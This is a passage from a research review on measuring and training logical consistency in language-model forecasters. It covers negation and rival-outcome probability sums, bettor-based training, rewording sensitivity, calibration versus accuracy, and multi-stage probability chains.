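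The best evidence comes from the GPT-5.1 system with web search. Its probabilities summed to totals about twice as far from 100% for sets of rival outcomes as for a statement and its negation. This is only mild evidence for surface agreement, because errors accumulate in larger sets. If every answer had an independent error of the same typical size, a set of about nine rivals would produce the whole difference.

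Some questions only look related. For example, a model that forces its probabilities for the Mars questions to total 100% has missed that their deadlines differ. Dragonevskiy's decoys, which pair a claim with the negation of an unrelated claim, are another example. If a model gives 60% to rain and 50% to "it is not the case that the train will be late", nothing is wrong with the total of 110%.

Dragonevskiy used his decoy pairs only to train a bettor. Nobody in the work described here has given such pairs to forecasters to see whether they wrongly make the probabilities add up. The test would be easy to run, and a forecaster that makes probabilities add up out of habit would tend to fail it.

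Dragonevskiy trained copies of Phi-3.5 against a bettor, and they kept most, but not all, of their consistency when he switched to an unfamiliar phrase for negation. He also tried the new phrase on copies of a Qwen model that he had trained on facts and a Brier term, without a bettor. The median profit a bettor could make from them was 0.128 with the new phrase and 0.118 with the familiar one, a difference well within the noise. These copies were much less consistent than the Phi-3.5 copies to begin with, but the consistency they had gained by learning which claims were true didn't depend on the phrase.

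Matta and colleagues found that telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step cut its error on two-step questions from 0.244 to 0.144, but barely changed its sensitivity to rewording, which went from 0.498 to 0.488. Each test used 200 questions.

Paleka and colleagues' correction program didn't reliably improve consistency on checks it hadn't used, which suggests that the agreement it produces is superficial. Dragonevskiy's evidence is more mixed. His theory predicts that training against a bettor who can bet on two questions at once will improve consistency on new pairs but not on relations among three. The results for conjunctions matched this prediction, but transitivity improved in all ten runs of his main experiment.

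He suggests that the gain extends to other claims that use the same words, so a model that learns to treat "higher than" consistently in pairs of claims also becomes more consistent about chains of three mountains. This would be a modest sign of reasoning, since the training data did not include those chains. But the untrained model was already nearly consistent on transitivity, so it had little room to improve.

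On resolved questions, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate in both comparisons of fifteen forecasters. This suggests that consistency reflects good reasoning, although general ability could explain the pattern. Researchers should compare a model with a forecaster who knows only how often such events usually happen, because a forecast of 50% is too easy to beat when most of them don't.

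The forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning showed that calibration alone is a poor substitute for accuracy. Matta and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had trained further on human feedback. Sample-based confidence was better calibrated in Nvidia's version (an error of 0.325, down from 0.365), but it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, down from 59%.

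Paleka and colleagues' checks involve at most three basic events. A researcher could extend the double conditional check to a project with twenty stages, asking in separate sessions for the chance that each stage succeeds if all the earlier ones have. If the model answers 98% every time, its answers imply about a 67% chance that the whole project succeeds. With only two stages, they would imply 96%. A model that gave the whole project about a 95% chance in both cases would be nearly right for two stages and badly wrong for twenty.

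The existing evidence comes from short chains of reasoning. Potash's models contradicted themselves more when a claim joined several linked facts, although those questions also used vaguer words. On Dragonevskiy's chained comparisons, the untrained Qwen model was right 73% of the time, copies trained on facts alone 94%, and copies trained on facts with the Brier term and the bettor 91%. Training against the bettor almost eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations, but it did not make the copies better at chaining comparisons than those trained on facts alone.
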